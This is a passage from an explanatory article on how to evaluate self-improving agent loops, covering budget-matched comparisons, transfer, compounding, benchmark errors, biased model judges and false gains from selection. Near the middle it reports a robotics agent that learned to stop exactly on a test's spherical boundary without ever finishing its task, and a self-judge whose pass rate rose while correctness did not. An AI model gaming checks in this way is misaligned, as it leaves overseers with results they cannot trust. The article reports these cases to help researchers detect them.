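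Revising the harness worked much better in games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 public games whose rules the agent must discover, every method had 2,000 actions per game. Letting the agent revise its memory, skills and tools while playing raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Memory alone accounted for about half of the gain with Claude and less than a third of the gain with GPT. On five longer games with a limit of 12 hours, the gains were smaller, at 6.4 and 3.9 points. The games give detailed feedback throughout, and a tool that compares two screens stays useful for the rest of the game. But the agent revised its harness separately for each game, so these results don't show that a harness built for one game works on others.

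*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) found a tie between the evolved and original harnesses on ALFWorld's household tasks when both had equal budgets. The evolved harness won on three tasks and lost on one, solving 65.7% overall against the original's 64.2%. Yet Zeng and colleagues found large gains on the same benchmark from methods that could lengthen the agent's short memory. Equal-budget results depend heavily on whether the starting harness has a large fault that the loop can fix.

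Even when search budgets are equal, the final agent may spend more on each task than the starting agent did, so a reader should also compare their tokens or dollars per task.

### Trying other benchmarks, other models and later tasks

If an agent evolved on one benchmark also beats its starting version on others, as the AIDE² agents did, overfitting to the first benchmark is unlikely to explain its gain. Chen and colleagues collected cases where gains did not transfer. In a study of a method called RRSI, one variant had the highest score on the tasks used for evolution, 92.8, but its average on unfamiliar tasks was within a point of the unevolved harness's. A gain that doesn't transfer can still be real, and a company that needs an agent only for spreadsheets can ignore a poor result on web browsing.

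A reported gain may mostly compensate for a weak starting agent, and changing the model can reveal this. The memory method ReasoningBank originally raised success on 684 web tasks from 46.7% to 53.9%. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* measured 55.3% on the same tasks without memory, using a newer model and a better harness.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) addresses the harder question of whether a loop can improve an agent, then improve it again when new tasks are added, without losing the first gain. It compares GEPA, Meta-Harness and RELAI-VCL on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. RELAI-VCL, which comes from the researchers' own company, rejects any edit that makes the agent worse at tasks it already solved. Each method could use 200 attempts to improve the agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then added 10 new tasks, tested the agent on all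 22, and allowed another 200 attempts.

Every agent attempted every task twice in each test, so the published percentages correspond to the following numbers of successful attempts.

| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round 1 (of 24) | All 22 tasks, after round 1 (of 44) | All 22 tasks, after round 2 (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 24 | 32 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 | 30 | 26 |
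| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 32 | 34 |

The paper concludes that only RELAI-VCL's gains compounded. Its total lead over the original agent, nine attempts out of 44, is fairly convincing for such a small test. The evidence for compounding is much weaker, because the second round added just two successes, on tasks that the method had been optimising. GEPA's supposed failure to transfer amounts to a single attempt. On the 10 new tasks alone, the figures imply that Meta-Harness did slightly better than RELAI-VCL after the first round, with 14 successes out of 20 against 13. The paper didn't test RELAI-VCL without its rule against regressions, so the experiment can't show that the rule was responsible for its results.

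Even a clear second gain would show only that improvements accumulate. Chen and colleagues reserve "compounding" for a loop whose proposer keeps getting better at improving agents, and showing that would take repeated swap tests. In some loops, the gains shrink instead. Three successive rounds of ECG-RSI, a system for reading heart recordings, added 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points on outside benchmarks. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that existing studies have not established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

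### Reading the changes and repairing the evaluator

A reader with access to the agent's files can compare the first version with the last. In the compounding experiment, GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round and 195 after the second, with the added text organised as lessons from named tasks. Meta-Harness instead improved how the agent detects that a command has finished, which could help with almost any task. Their scores on the first 12 tasks differed by only one success, which hardly distinguished them.

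If one change seems responsible for most of a gain, researchers can test this by adding only that change to the starting agent, as Zeng and colleagues did in their one-sentence audit. Reading can also expose behaviour that passes every test without being useful. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop that accepted changes only after trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task, yet the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

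Failed tasks deserve the same attention as suspicious successes. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* examined 74 tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark, chosen because agents often failed them. All 74 had problems in the benchmark, and in 35 the agent had also made mistakes. Because these tasks were chosen for their many failures, the share of faulty tasks is probably lower in the benchmark as a whole. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, another benchmark, corrected 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, including some whose instructions didn't match their tests.

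After the scoring method is repaired, both the first and last agents need to be rescored. Otherwise, the measured improvement will include the effect of the repair.

If the grader is a model, using a different model for the final test doesn't guarantee independence. Suppose the loop's judge has a systematic bias *b* towards some kinds of work, such as long answers, and the final judge shares a fraction λ of it. The final test then overstates the average gain by

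λ × (*b* for the last agent − *b* for the first agent).

If the loop raised *b* by 10 points and the judges share 60% of the bias, the final test overstates the improvement by 6 points. In one self-play experiment, a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. Estimating λ requires a source of grades without the bias, such as expert labels or a program that checks the result directly.

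### How often papers report these checks

Chen and colleagues audited papers that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in their title or abstract up to 17 October 2026. Of these papers, 90 apply the term to their own system, and the table shows how many of the 90 reported each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Studies out of 90 |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks used in development | 81 |
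| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 54 |
| Comparison with an alternative at an equal budget | 33 |
| At least two full runs with separate evaluation | 20 |

These figures are probably too generous. An AI assistant did the first reading, and when a person independently coded 30 of the papers, a third reader agreed with the person in 174 of 177 disagreements. In the human-coded sample, only 45% of the studies that call themselves recursively self-improving used fully separate tasks, compared with 60% in the full count. A result may still be correct when a check is missing, but the reader can't tell. Hu and Tang cite a separate audit of 41 papers by Arce, which also found that studies of self-improving agents commonly leave out controls.

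### A rise from 40% to 46%

Suppose a paper reports that its loop raised an agent's success rate from 40% to 46% after testing 50 candidates on the same 60 tasks. One attempt at each of 60 tasks can give 45% or 46.7%, but not 46%. The researchers either rounded 46.7% down or averaged several attempts, and the reliability of the result depends heavily on which they did.

If the starting agent can never solve half of the tasks and solves each of the others 80% of the time, its score has a standard deviation of 3.7 points with one attempt per task. Even if all 50 candidates were just as good as the starting agent, the best of their scores would exceed its score by about 8 points on average, which is more than the paper's claimed gain. A loop that improved nothing would show a gain at least as large as the claimed one roughly 70% of the time. With five attempts per task, the average false gain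 falls to 3.7 points, but such a loop would still show a gain of 6 points or more about 10% of the time.

The paper therefore shows that the loop found an agent with a higher score on these tasks, but not that the agent is better, even on the same tasks. The loop may still have worked, because a true improvement of 6 points would be consistent with the same results.

Extra attempts could also explain the rise. If the starting agent tried every task twice and always submitted a correct answer when it had one, it would solve 48%. If it chose correctly seven times out of eight when the two attempts disagreed, it would solve 46%. A reader should look for added attempts in the code and check the cost per task before attributing the rise to a better way of working.

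The most useful next step is to run the first and final agents on new tasks. If the final agent really solves 92% of the feasible tasks instead of 80%, about 260 new tasks with one attempt each would be enough to detect the gain with 80% power. If only 60 new tasks are available, five attempts at each would give nearly the same power. That would take 600 attempts across the two agents, compared with at least 3,060 for the loop.

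If this test shows a gain of 5 points, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 9 points. The agent has then probably improved, and it is worth repeating the whole run, even though that takes much more compute. If the gain is 1 point, the interval runs from about −3 to 5. The agent might still be slightly better, but a true gain of 6 points, as claimed, would be very unlikely.
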